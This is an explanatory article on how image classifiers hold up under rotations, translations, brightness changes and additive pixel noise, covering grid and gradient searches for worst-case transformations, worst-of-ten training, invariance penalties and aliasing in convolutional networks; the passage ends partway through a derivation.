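# Robustness of image classifiers to structured transformations and to additive noise

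## How a transformation of an image differs from noise added to it

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "stop sign". Its accuracy is the share of test pictures that it labels correctly. Its robustness is the extent to which its output stays the same when a picture changes in a way that should make no difference. To test robustness, researchers either add noise, which changes each pixel by a small number, or transform the whole picture by rotating, shifting, stretching, brightening or darkening it. A person can usually still recognise the picture easily after either kind of change. Most early work dealt with noise. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, argued that transformations need separate study because tilted and off-centre objects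 turn up in ordinary photographs, while a carefully computed pattern of pixel changes is unlikely to appear by chance.

### Adding a number to each pixel

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 1,024 numbers, each from 0 for black to 1 for white. (A colour image has three numbers per pixel.) This list is a vector x in a space of 1,024 dimensions. The classifier f computes a score for every label from x and outputs the label with the highest score. An additive perturbation is a second vector δ with the same number of entries, and the classifier receives x + δ in place of x.

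There are two common ways to measure the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any pixel. The ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of the whole change, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Once a tester has picked a norm and a limit ε, the allowed images form a norm ball around x:

{ x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

A common limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses this limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

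The perturbation δ can be random or chosen. Random noise is drawn from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the classifier, such as an independent Gaussian for each pixel. A chosen perturbation is found by searching for a δ that makes a particular classifier fail on a particular image. Suppose the gap between the scores of two labels depends linearly on 1,024 pixels, each with a weight of +w or −w, and each pixel may change by up to ε. Someone who knows the signs of the weights can change every pixel in the harmful direction and shift the gap by 1,024εw. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is √1,024 × εw, or 32εw. The chosen perturbation therefore shifts the gap 32 times as much under the same limit per pixel. Real networks are not linear, but the calculation explains why high accuracy under noise is weak evidence of how a classifier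 handles the worst perturbation within that limit.

Engstrom and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is "visually similar" to an image x but receives a different label. Visual similarity has no precise definition, so researchers mostly use closeness in a norm instead. Two images that are close enough in norm do look alike, but two images that look alike can be far apart in norm, even when they differ only by an ordinary change.

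### Moving or relighting the whole picture

A structured transformation takes an image x and a short list of parameters θ and returns a new image T(x; θ). Geometric transformations, such as rotation, translation, scaling and shearing, move the content of the image. Photometric transformations change intensity or colour without moving the content. Spatial robustness means robustness to geometric transformations, especially rotations and translations.

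For a rotation by an angle φ about the centre, followed by a shift of s pixels across and t pixels along the other axis, the parameter list is θ = (φ, s, t). Content at position (u, v), counted from the centre, moves to

u′ = u cos φ − v sin φ + s

v′ = u sin φ + v cos φ + t

Software normally runs this backwards. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, set out the procedure. For each pixel of the new image, one computes the position in the old image from which its content came:

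u = (u′ − s) cos φ + (v′ − t) sin φ

v = −(u′ − s) sin φ + (v′ − t) cos φ

Scaling and shearing fit the same scheme. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) gives the inverse formulas: the inverse of scaling by λ divides both coordinates by λ, and the inverse of shearing by m maps (u, v) to (u − mv, v).

The computed position rarely falls exactly on a pixel. Interpolation supplies a value for the points in between, and the usual kind, bilinear interpolation, takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels:

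I(u, v) = Σ p(i, j) · (1 − |u − i|) · (1 − |v − j|)

p(i, j) is the value of the old image at pixel (i, j), and the sum runs over the four corners of the grid square that contains (u, v). For a point a quarter of the way across its square and halfway up, the two nearer corners each have weight 0.375 and the two farther ones each have weight 0.125. If the nearer corners both have the value 0.2 and the farther ones have the values 0.6 and 1.0, the new pixel has the value 0.35.

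Because of interpolation, a rotation blurs the image slightly as well as moving its contents, and the blur accumulates over successive rotations. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) point out in *TSS* that two successive rotations by 15° give a slightly different image from one rotation by 30°. Interpolation also makes it harder to prove a classifier robust over a range of angles. A shift leaves an empty strip at the border, which has to be filled. Engstrom and colleagues fill it with black in their main tests, while Li and colleagues reflect the image at its edge when they certify translations. Fully specifying T(x; θ) therefore requires stating the interpolation and the padding as well as the angle and the shift.

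For photometric transformations, Batten and colleagues replace each pixel value ξ with αξ + β, where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. Li and colleagues write the same family as eᵏ(x + b), which adds b to every pixel and then multiplies by the positive factor eᵏ.

### One striped image

Suppose a 32 by 32 greyscale image has columns that alternate between black (0) and white (1). Shifting it one pixel to the right, with the rightmost column moving to the left edge, preserves the striped pattern but turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. The change has an ℓ∞ norm of 1, the maximum on this scale, and an ℓ2 norm of √1,024 = 32. Perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 have an ℓ2 norm of at most 32 × 8/255, or about 1.0, so the shift's ℓ2 norm is roughly 32 times the largest in the ball.

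Shifting this image by two pixels reproduces it exactly, so the distance is zero. Shifting it by half a pixel with bilinear interpolation averages one black and one white neighbour at every pixel, which turns the whole image a uniform grey. This erases the pattern, but the ℓ2 norm of the change is only 16, half that of the one-pixel shift, which preserves the pattern.

Stripes one pixel wide are an extreme case. In an image that brightens evenly from black at the left edge to white at the right, a one-pixel shift (with the edge column repeated instead of wrapped round) changes no pixel by more than 1/31, or 0.032, just over 8/255. Photographs lie between these cases, with smooth areas that hardly change and sharp edges that change a great deal. The norm of the change produced by a given shift therefore depends on the image.

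Enlarging the ball around the striped image to include the shifted copy does not help. The ball would need a radius of 1 in ℓ∞ or 32 in ℓ2, and it would then contain every possible greyscale image of that size, including images of horses and stop signs. No useful classifier gives all of these images the same label.

### The same change as an additive perturbation

Formally, every transformation is an additive perturbation. If δ = T(x; θ) − x, then x + δ is the transformed image. Li and colleagues use a rewriting of this kind in their proofs. But this δ depends on the image. Adding the δ that rotates a photograph of a horse to a photograph of a car produces an unrotated car with a double outline of a horse on top.

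A transformation also allows far fewer δ than a norm ball does. In a norm ball, 1,024 pixel values can vary separately, while a rotation with a shift has only three parameters. As the angle alone varies, T(x; θ) traces a curve through the space of images, and when the two shifts vary as well, it traces a curved three-dimensional surface. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, call such a set the image appearance manifold. Because it has so few dimensions, a tester can cover it by brute force. Ten values for each of three parameters make 1,000 images to try, whereas ten values for each of 1,024 pixels would make 10 to the power 1,024. Methods that follow the classifier's gradient work well in norm balls but often miss the worst rotation, even though there are so few parameters to search.

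A uniform brightness change is a borderline case between the two families. It adds the same constant b to every pixel, so δ is the same for every image as long as no pixel reaches pure black or pure white. Its ℓ∞ norm is |b|, and for the 1,024-pixel image its ℓ2 norm is 32|b|. All brightness changes up to 8/255 therefore lie inside the ℓ∞ ball of that radius, along a single line through its centre, and a classifier that withstands every perturbation in the ball withstands them too. This guarantee covers only a small part of the range that Li and colleagues consider, which extends to 40%, more than ten times the limit. A contrast change belongs with the transformations, since multiplying by α adds (α − 1)x, which varies from image to image.

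### Counting errors under transformation

A classifier is invariant to a transformation if transforming the input leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if its output changes in a corresponding way, as when shifting an image by three pixels shifts a map of detected edges by three pixels. Labels should be invariant, but real classifiers achieve this only in part. Several quantities measure how invariant a classifier is over a fixed range Θ of allowed transformation parameters. In what follows, y is the correct label.

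- Random accuracy is the probability that f(T(x; θ)) = y when θ is a random draw from Θ.
- Worst-case accuracy is the share of images for which f(T(x; θ)) = y holds for every θ in Θ.
- Consistency is the probability that f(T(x; θ)) = f(x) for a random θ, whether or not f(x) was right.

An example with ten invented images shows how these differ. Suppose the allowed rotations are −20°, −10°, 0°, 10° and 20°, all equally likely, and the classifier behaves as follows.

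| Images | Unrotated image | Correct label at | Same label as unrotated at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right | 5 of 5 angles | 5 of 5 angles |
| 3 | right | 4 of 5 angles | 4 of 5 angles |
| 2 | wrong | 0 of 5 angles | 5 of 5 angles |

Accuracy on the unrotated images is 80%. Of the 50 pairs of image and angle, 25 + 12 receive the correct label, so random accuracy is 74%. Five images are classified correctly at every angle, so worst-case accuracy is 50%. Consistency is (25 + 12 + 10)/50, or 94%, because the two images that the classifier gets wrong receive the same wrong label at every angle and so count as consistent. Consistency doesn't depend on whether labels are correct, so a classifier that outputs "horse" for every image has a consistency of 100%.

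Worst-case accuracy cannot exceed random accuracy over the same range, but it is harder to establish. Suppose the three fragile images fail only at 20° or −20°, and a tester tries only −10°, 0° and 10°. The tester will report 80%. A search that leaves some transformations untried can miss failures, but any failure it finds is real, so its result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof that the prediction does not change anywhere in a stated set of perturbations or transformations. The share of images that are classified correctly and have a certificate is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

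The same distinction between average and worst case runs through training. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss L, a number that measures how far the scores are from favouring the correct label. Data augmentation does this on randomly transformed copies of the images. Adversarial training aims at the worst copy instead:

minimise, over the weights, the average over images of max L( f(T(x; θ)), y ), with the maximum over θ in Θ

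For additive perturbations, x + δ replaces T(x; θ) and the norm ball replaces Θ. In practice, training alternates between searching for a damaging version of each training image and updating the weights to reduce the loss on that version. Engstrom and colleagues use a crude search that draws ten random rotations and shifts of each image, computes the loss on each, and selects the one with the highest loss for training. This takes ten evaluations of the network per image, where ordinary training needs one, and makes the whole training run about six times as long. The network trains on the worst version the search finds, which may not be the worst possible one.

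### When the label stops being right

All of these measures assume that the transformation does not change the correct label. This holds in the simple case given by Li and colleagues, where a photograph of a car rotated by 10° still shows a car. But a 6 rotated by 180° looks like a 9, and a classifier that still output "6" would be invariant and wrong. Large shifts push the object out of the frame, and enough added brightness turns any picture white. Norm balls have the same problem at large ε. Every greyscale image lies within 0.5 of uniform grey in the ℓ∞ norm, so at ε = 0.5 the balls around images of a horse and a stop sign both contain that uniform grey image, and no classifier can label every point in both balls correctly.

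The formulas do not determine the range Θ of allowed transformations. Researchers choose it by judging which transformations preserve an image's content, and the choice depends on the task, since handwritten digits have a right way up but microscope images of cells do not. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° and shifts of about 10% of the image's width (3 pixels on CIFAR-10), limits they chose to keep the images visually similar. Worst-case accuracy depends on Θ, so it is hard to interpret unless the range is also reported.

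### Manitest

Fawzi and Frossard measured the smallest transformation that changes the classifier's label for each image, without fixing a range, and averaged the results over many images to get an invariance score. As far as Engstrom and colleagues know, Fawzi and Frossard were the first to observe that small rotations and translations can fool neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Fawzi and Frossard measured the size of a transformation by its length along the manifold. They added up the small ℓ2 changes between neighbouring images on the shortest path from the original to the transformed version, then divided the sum by the norm of the image. Distance between parameters would not work because it would mean adding degrees to pixels. Straight-line ℓ2 distance between images fails once the moved object no longer overlaps its old position, because a slight shift and a large shift with a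 rotation are then equally far from the original. On the striped image, a shift of two pixels has a straight-line distance of zero, but its length along the manifold is 64 before dividing by the norm, or 32 for each pixel of shift.

The algorithm lays a grid over the transformation's parameters, with steps of half a pixel for translation, 9° for rotation and 0.1 for scale. It searches outwards from the untransformed image in order of increasing distance and stops at the first point where the classifier's label changes. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limits the method to transformations with about six or fewer.

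Classifiers with similar accuracy could have different invariance scores. On MNIST, a small convolutional network and a classifier with hand-designed features had test errors of 0.7% and 0.8%, but their scores for translations were 1.7 and 2.1. On CIFAR-10, going from two layers to three cut the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the invariance score strongly. Even so, for images with an average score or below, Fawzi and Frossard could hardly tell the original from the version that changed the three-layer network's label. These networks were very small, so their particular scores are weak evidence about later ones. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, extended the method to networks trained on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, by replacing the outward sweep with steps along the classifier's gradient. They also defined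 a score for random transformations, the distance at which a random transformation changes the prediction at least half the time.

Engstrom et al. preferred to state a range of degrees and pixels rather than a length along a manifold, because such a length is hard to picture. Batten et al. and Cohen et al. also work with fixed ranges.

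## Searching for the worst rotation and translation

A rotation combined with a shift has only three parameters, so a tester can look for the worst combination by trying many of them. Engstrom and colleagues did this for a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a larger ResNet, ResNet-50, on ImageNet. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, and a ResNet is a deep convolutional network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. As before, the rotations were up to 30° either way and the shifts up to 3 pixels, or 24 pixels on the larger ImageNet pictures.

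The work first circulated in 2017, and Engstrom and colleagues published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Its scores come from networks of that period, so a classifier built in 2026 could score quite differently.

### Gradient steps, random draws and a full grid

The most thorough search was a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations for each image. The angles are 2° apart, and the shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on the small images and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. An image counts as correct only if the network labels all 775 versions correctly. Another search, worst-of-10, needs much less computation. It draws ten combinations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

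The gradient search starts from one random combination and takes 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Bilinear interpolation makes this possible, because the pixels of the transformed image then vary continuously with the angle and the shifts. The effect of the angle φ on the loss L is a sum over all pixels,

dL/dφ = Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ) · (∂xᵢ/∂φ)

where xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the transformed image. The same formula works for the two shifts. To compute ∂L/∂xᵢ a tester must have the network's weights, whereas the grid and the random draws require only its outputs.

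| Accuracy of the standard network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

For nearly every image that the CIFAR-10 network classified correctly, some modest rotation and translation made it fail. The gradient search missed most of these failures. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it lowered accuracy about as much as a single random draw did, and since the search starts from a random draw, its 200 steps added almost nothing. Trying ten random draws lowered accuracy more than the gradient search did on all three datasets.

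Random draws work well on images that the network misclassifies at many combinations of rotation and translation. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images had errors at only a few combinations in the grid, while a sizeable minority had errors at 20% or more. If 20% of combinations cause an error, ten independent draws will find at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If only 1% do, the probability is about 10%. Because random draws can find these errors, no attack is needed to cause them, and holding a camera slightly askew may be enough.

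Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. Grid search lowered accuracy to 70.98% on MNIST, 24.71% on CIFAR-10 and 44.98% on ImageNet with rotations alone, and to 89.80%, 66.17% and 60.42% with shifts alone. Combining the two mattered most on MNIST, where 29% of the digits were misclassified under rotations alone, 10% under shifts alone and 74% under both. At least a third of all the digits were therefore classified correctly under each change separately but misclassified under the combination.

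### Why the gradient search gets stuck

Each gradient step was 1% of the parameter range, so 200 steps were enough to cross it, but the shape of the loss made the search difficult. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few images against the angle and the horizontal shift, and found surfaces with many peaks, most of them low. A search that always climbs will stop at the nearest peak, even if a much higher one is a few degrees away. The MNIST surfaces had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no useful direction.

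They also marked every angle at which the network misclassified each of 50 ImageNet photographs. The network could be wrong at one angle, right a little further on and wrong again beyond that, so a search had no single critical angle to approach.

The loss also has many peaks in pixel space, but earlier experiments had found that searches from different starting points reached peaks that were about equally high, so it hardly mattered which one a search found. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that searches over rotations and translations differ because they have only three parameters. With a thousand or more pixels to adjust, a point that is a peak in some directions will often have a way up in another, so a search is less likely to get stuck there.

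An attack that moves pixels separately gives this explanation some support. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel its own small displacement, which makes 2,048 parameters for a 32 by 32 image. The method uses gradients to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is low when the network gives the wrong label. The second measures how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, so it penalises uneven distortion but is zero when the whole image shifts uniformly. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people who compared the resulting images found them closer to the originals than images from norm-bounded attacks.

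Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran this attack against ordinary networks, targeting each wrong label in turn. It succeeded in 92.6% of attempts on MNIST and 83.4% on CIFAR-10. Gradient-based search can therefore find damaging movements of image content when there are thousands of parameters. The comparison with rotation is loose, though, because the attack penalises large distortions instead of setting a fixed limit on them.

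Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, tried a local search that uses no gradients. It randomly changes the worst transformation found so far, keeps the result if it is worse for the network, and takes larger steps after a success and smaller ones after a failure. On small MNIST networks, accuracy was 37.61% after ten evaluations of this search and 37.87% after a hundred, compared with 27.19% after ten independent random draws and zero after the grid search. Local search did badly with or without gradients, which is consistent with the loss having many low peaks. Barbany Mayor also suggests that it did badly because the damaging transformations usually lie near the edges of the range, which a search starting in the middle seldom reaches.

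These results cast doubt on other gradient methods too. Engstrom and colleagues object that it is unclear how close ManiFool, the gradient method of Kanbak and colleagues, comes to the result of an exhaustive search. If ManiFool stops short of that result, it will overstate a network's robustness.

### Black corners and lost edges

Rotating or shifting an image can push part of the object out of the frame, and the network might fail for that reason alone. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed every image on a larger black canvas before transforming it, so that nothing was cropped, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet, so cropping cannot be the main cause of the errors.

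Lost content may be a minor cause of the failures. On CIFAR-10, the black canvas raised accuracy under shifts alone from 66.17% to 83.38%, as expected if lost content caused some of the earlier failures, but it lowered accuracy under rotations alone from 24.71% to 12.44%. On ImageNet, the canvas lowered accuracy under shifts from 60.42% to 28.03%, perhaps because a network that always sees the picture in the middle of a black frame comes to rely on that position.

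Filling the empty corners with a mirror image of the picture's edge didn't remove the errors either. In a separate CIFAR-10 experiment, the standard network scored 5.37% under the grid with mirrored corners and 8.08% with black ones. The choice of filling mattered more for networks trained on rotated images. One trained with black corners scored 59.87% when tested with black corners and 40.55% with mirrored ones. Training with mirrored corners gave 53.95% on mirrored tests and 41.46% on black ones, and alternating between the two fillings gave 56.95% on black and 52.60% on mirrored. These networks had evidently learned, in part, to cope with a particular kind of corner. That matters in practice because a tilted camera records more of the scene and so produces neither kind.

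### Training on the worst of ten

The obvious remedy, data augmentation with random rotations and shifts, nearly solved the problem on MNIST and helped a great deal on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it raised accuracy under the grid search by less than two points and lowered accuracy on unchanged photographs by ten. Engstrom and colleagues then trained on the worst of ten randomly transformed copies of each image. At test time they also tried voting, in which the network labels several slightly transformed copies of the input and the most common label becomes the prediction.

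| Training, with rotations to 30° | MNIST, grid | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% | 75.96% |
| Random copies | 95.79% | 58.90% | 32.90% | 65.96% |
| Worst of ten copies | 97.32% | 69.17% | 52.76% | 76.14% |
| Worst of ten copies, with voting | 96.95% | 77.33% | 56.45% | 74.92% |

Training on random copies gives different results from training on the worst of ten because random copies minimize an average loss. An image that the network gets wrong at 2% of angles adds little to that average, so ordinary augmentation does little to correct such failures. Picking the worst of ten copies finds these failures more often and trains the network on them. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the grid search by almost 20 points without lowering it on unchanged photographs. Engstrom and colleagues expected a better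 search to improve the result further, but a grid search inside the training loop would require hundreds of times as much computation.

Training on a wider range than the test range gave mixed results. With rotations of up to 40° and slightly larger shifts, worst-of-10 training reached 71.15% on CIFAR-10 but fell to 50.23% on ImageNet. Combining the wider range with voting gave the best scores on MNIST (98.47%) and CIFAR-10 (81.52%).

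Voting draws rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% of the width. It requires no new training, but it doesn't reliably make standard networks more robust. It raised their grid score on ImageNet from 31.42% to 40.21% but lowered it on MNIST from 26.02% to 18.80%. It also cut the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 92.62% to 80.37%, which is expected because the network handles rotations badly and was voting on rotated copies. Voting helps once training has made most of the votes reliable.

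Adversarial training against additive perturbations did not provide robustness to rotations and translations. An MNIST network trained against perturbations in an ℓ∞ ball had 1.20% accuracy when a grid search chose the worst rotation and translation for each image.

### Penalising a change of output

Worst-of-10 training rewards the correct label on the transformed copy. It doesn't compare the network's output on that copy with its output on the original. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, added a penalty for any difference between the two. For an image x with label y and a transformed copy x′, the network minimises

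L(f(x′), y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. For D they used, among other measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the network assigns label c the probability p(c) on the copy and q(c) on the original, the divergence is the sum over all labels of p(c) · log(p(c)/q(c)). It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose a network with two labels gives "horse" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on the rotated copy. Both answers are right, but D is 0.31, so training still pushes the two outputs together before the label has a chance to flip.

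They tested a 32-layer ResNet with the same 775-point grid on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unchanged | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unchanged | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random copies | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random copies and penalty | 89.47% | 73.22% | 96.23% | 90.92% |
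| Worst of ten copies | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst of ten copies and penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

The penalty removed over a fifth of the errors that remained after worst-of-10 training. Training on random copies with the penalty did slightly better than training on the worst of ten without it, and took much less computation. Searching harder during training helped little. Using twenty draws instead of ten raised one CIFAR-10 score from 77.34% to 77.52% and took about three times as long. Yang and colleagues chose λ by its grid accuracy on the test images, which somewhat favours the penalised networks, but they report that these networks stayed ahead over a wide range of λ.

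Gradient search was more useful in training than in testing. It was still a weak test, as one CIFAR-10 network scored 88.15% against gradient search and 77.72% against the grid. But when training copies were chosen by a random start followed by five gradient steps, and combined with a penalty, they gave the best CIFAR-10 result, 78.93%. This weakens one of the explanations that Engstrom and colleagues gave for why training with ManiFool helped less than worst-of-10 training, which was that gradient methods meet obstacles. The gradient copies did a little worse than the worst of ten without a penalty, at 69.74% against 71.17%, but better with one. A search can therefore miss the worst transformation and still supply good training examples.

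Yang and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, robustness to transformations need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Suppose that all possible images divide into non-overlapping sets, each containing the transformed versions of one picture, and that the label probabilities are the same for every image in a set. The best output for one image is then the best for its whole set, so a classifier that gives one output per set can reach the lowest possible ordinary loss. Such a classifier is invariant, so its worst-case loss equals its ordinary loss, and both are as low as possible. The argument fails for norm balls because they overlap, and two overlapping balls may require different labels for the same image.

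The experiments only partly fit the theorem. Accuracy on unchanged images rose on SVHN, where house numbers already appear at many angles, but fell by more than a percentage point on CIFAR-10. Real training sets are finite. The grid also covers a range centred on each test image, so the ranges for a picture and its tilted copy overlap but are not identical.

### Networks with rotation built in

Networks can also be designed to be equivariant to rotation. Dumont and colleagues compared three such designs with ordinary networks. Group-equivariant networks apply each filter in four orientations, 90° apart, and in mirror image. Harmonic networks use filters built from circular waves and cover every angle. Oriented response networks rotate their filters during the computation. The tests allowed shifts of 3 pixels but rotations of only 10°, and the score was the average share of transformations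 that changed a correct label. Because this score measures average failure, it cannot be compared with the grid scores above.

On MNIST the share was 6.2% for the ordinary network, 3.4% for the group-equivariant one and 20.5% for the harmonic one, so an equivariant design did not always help. On ImageNet an oriented response network reduced the share from 6.8% to 5.7%, though it did slightly worse than the ordinary network on shifts alone. Additive perturbations still fooled almost every network.

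The largest gain came on CIFAR-10, where the share fell from 88.4% to 70.1%, but those figures look odd. The ordinary network failed on 88.8% of shifts of up to 3 pixels, while the standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues was right 88.54% of the time under random shifts of the same size. Dumont and colleagues also found that their ordinary network handled only pictures of birds well, and concluded that it had learned nearly invariant features for birds. The same pattern would appear if some fault in preparing the pictures made the network answer "bird" to almost every transformed picture. The CIFAR-10 comparison is therefore weak evidence for equivariant designs.

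Yang and colleagues tested a group-equivariant ResNet on the full grid. With standard training it scored 16.85% on CIFAR-10, better than the ordinary network's 9.52% but still very poor. Equivariance to quarter turns evidently gives little protection against a 20° rotation. Training on randomly rotated copies raised the score to 71.64%, about the same as an ordinary ResNet trained on the worst of ten copies and lower than one also trained with the penalty. On SVHN, ordinary networks trained with the penalty also beat all three equivariant or transformation-correcting designs in the comparison.

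### Vision transformers and later work

All the networks discussed so far are convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches at fixed positions, turns each patch into a list of numbers and computes the label from the relations among the patches. Shifting a picture by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch, so vision transformers might lose more accuracy than convolutional networks.

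*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a finer grid of 2,511 combinations, made from nine horizontal and nine vertical shifts of up to 16 pixels and 31 rotations of up to 30°. Transformers and ResNets all lost accuracy. Transformers with patches 16 pixels wide held up about as well as ResNets of comparable size, while those with patches 32 pixels wide lost much more. These models date from 2021, so their results, like those of the earlier ResNets, are a poor guide to how the best classifiers score now.

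In the July 2026 preprint *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned networks to base their answers on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation. Their method first finds the regions of the original picture that suffice for the network's prediction, then trains the network to favour the corresponding regions in the transformed picture.

The gains were small. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 67.65% to 68.34% on rotated photographs and from 75.82% to 76.67% on rescaled ones, but fell from 80.34% to 80.22% on unchanged ones. ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, improved on rescaled and stretched photographs, but its accuracy on rotated ones fell from 75.38% to 75.22%. Jiao and colleagues also claim improvements for a vision transformer, but the table they cite has no scores for these transformations, and drafting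 notes remain in the text. Their results do not establish worst-case accuracy, because they used a fixed list of transformations, such as rotations by 15°, 30° and 45° each way, and did not search for the worst one.

### What a finer search finds

The errors that a grid search finds are real, but the search may miss others between grid points. The angles that cause errors fall in separate intervals, so a classifier that is correct at 10° and 12° may still be wrong at 11°.

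Yang and colleagues repeated some tests with a finer grid to measure how much the standard one misses. The finer grid had ten values for each shift and 75 angles, giving 7,500 combinations instead of 775. Worst-case accuracy fell by less than a point on SVHN and by one to two and a half points on CIFAR-10. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on the worst of ten transformed copies of each image, fell from 70.35% to 68.28%. They judged the difference minor and kept the coarser grid to save computation. That seems reasonable for ranking training methods, since the gaps between methods were mostly larger, but about two in every hundred images passed the coarse test and failed the finer one for that CIFAR-10 network.

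A search misses more when there are more parameters. Barbany Mayor added shearing and separate horizontal and vertical scaling to the rotation and shifts, for six parameters in total. An MNIST network trained on the worst of ten random draws from this larger range scored 75.91% when tested on the worst of ten draws and 39.58% when tested on the worst of a hundred. A grid with five values for each of the three new parameters would need 96,875 versions of every image and would still leave gaps between its points. Ruling out errors in those gaps requires a certificate that covers the whole continuous range.

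## How often small random transformations change the prediction

A grid search looks for a rotation or shift that makes a classifier fail. Most camera movement is accidental, so it also matters how often a small random change alters the label. The smallest such change is a shift of one pixel, which researchers long expected to have no effect on the predictions of convolutional networks. Kunihiko Fukushima claimed this in the 1980s of the neocognitron, the forerunner of these networks. Convolutional layers apply the same filters at every position, which makes them equivariant to shifts. If the network then sums each map of filter responses over all positions, the totals, and therefore the label, stay the same apart from effects at the edges.

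### One-pixel shifts

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained networks on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. They made pairs of images that differed by a one-pixel shift and counted how often a network gave the two images different top labels.

They made the pairs in four ways. In the first, they cut a random square out of the photograph and resized it to the network's input size, as is usual in training, then moved the square one pixel diagonally. In the second, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a black frame 224 pixels wide and moved it by one pixel. In the third, they filled the frame with colours blended from the photograph instead of black. In the fourth, they left the photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

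The table gives results for networks from two software libraries, PyTorch and Keras.

| Share of images whose label changed | Moved crop | Shrunk photograph in black frame |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Moving the crop changes the prediction twice as often in one version of ResNet-50 as in the other. The two versions share a design, so details of training and software have a large effect. The probability of the original top label moved by an average of 3 to 9 percentage points, depending on the network and the method, so near-ties between two labels do not explain all the changes.

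### Subsampling and aliasing

Azulay and Weiss gave two explanations, one about the design of the networks and one about their training. The first is that most convolutional networks subsample, repeatedly discarding every second row and column of their feature maps to save computation. For example, keeping the first and third values of the row 0, 1, 0, 1 gives 0, 0. If the row shifts by one pixel and the last value moves to the front, it becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, and keeping the first and third values gives 1, 1.

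This effect is called aliasing. According to the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, it can occur when a repeating pattern is sampled fewer than two times per cycle. The pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 repeats every two pixels, so keeping every second value gives only one sample per cycle.

Blurring the row before subsampling removes the problem. With the weights (1, 2, 1)/4, each value becomes a quarter of its left neighbour plus half of itself plus a quarter of its right neighbour. If the row wraps round at its ends, every 0 becomes (1 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and every 1 becomes (0 + 2 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 0.5 both before and after the shift, but the blur has also removed the stripes.

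Azulay and Weiss proved that subsampling is harmless when a map is smooth enough. Let r(x) be the filter's response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the network keeps. If the map meets the condition of the sampling theorem, the kept values determine all the others through a fixed interpolation function B:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

Adding this up over every position x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

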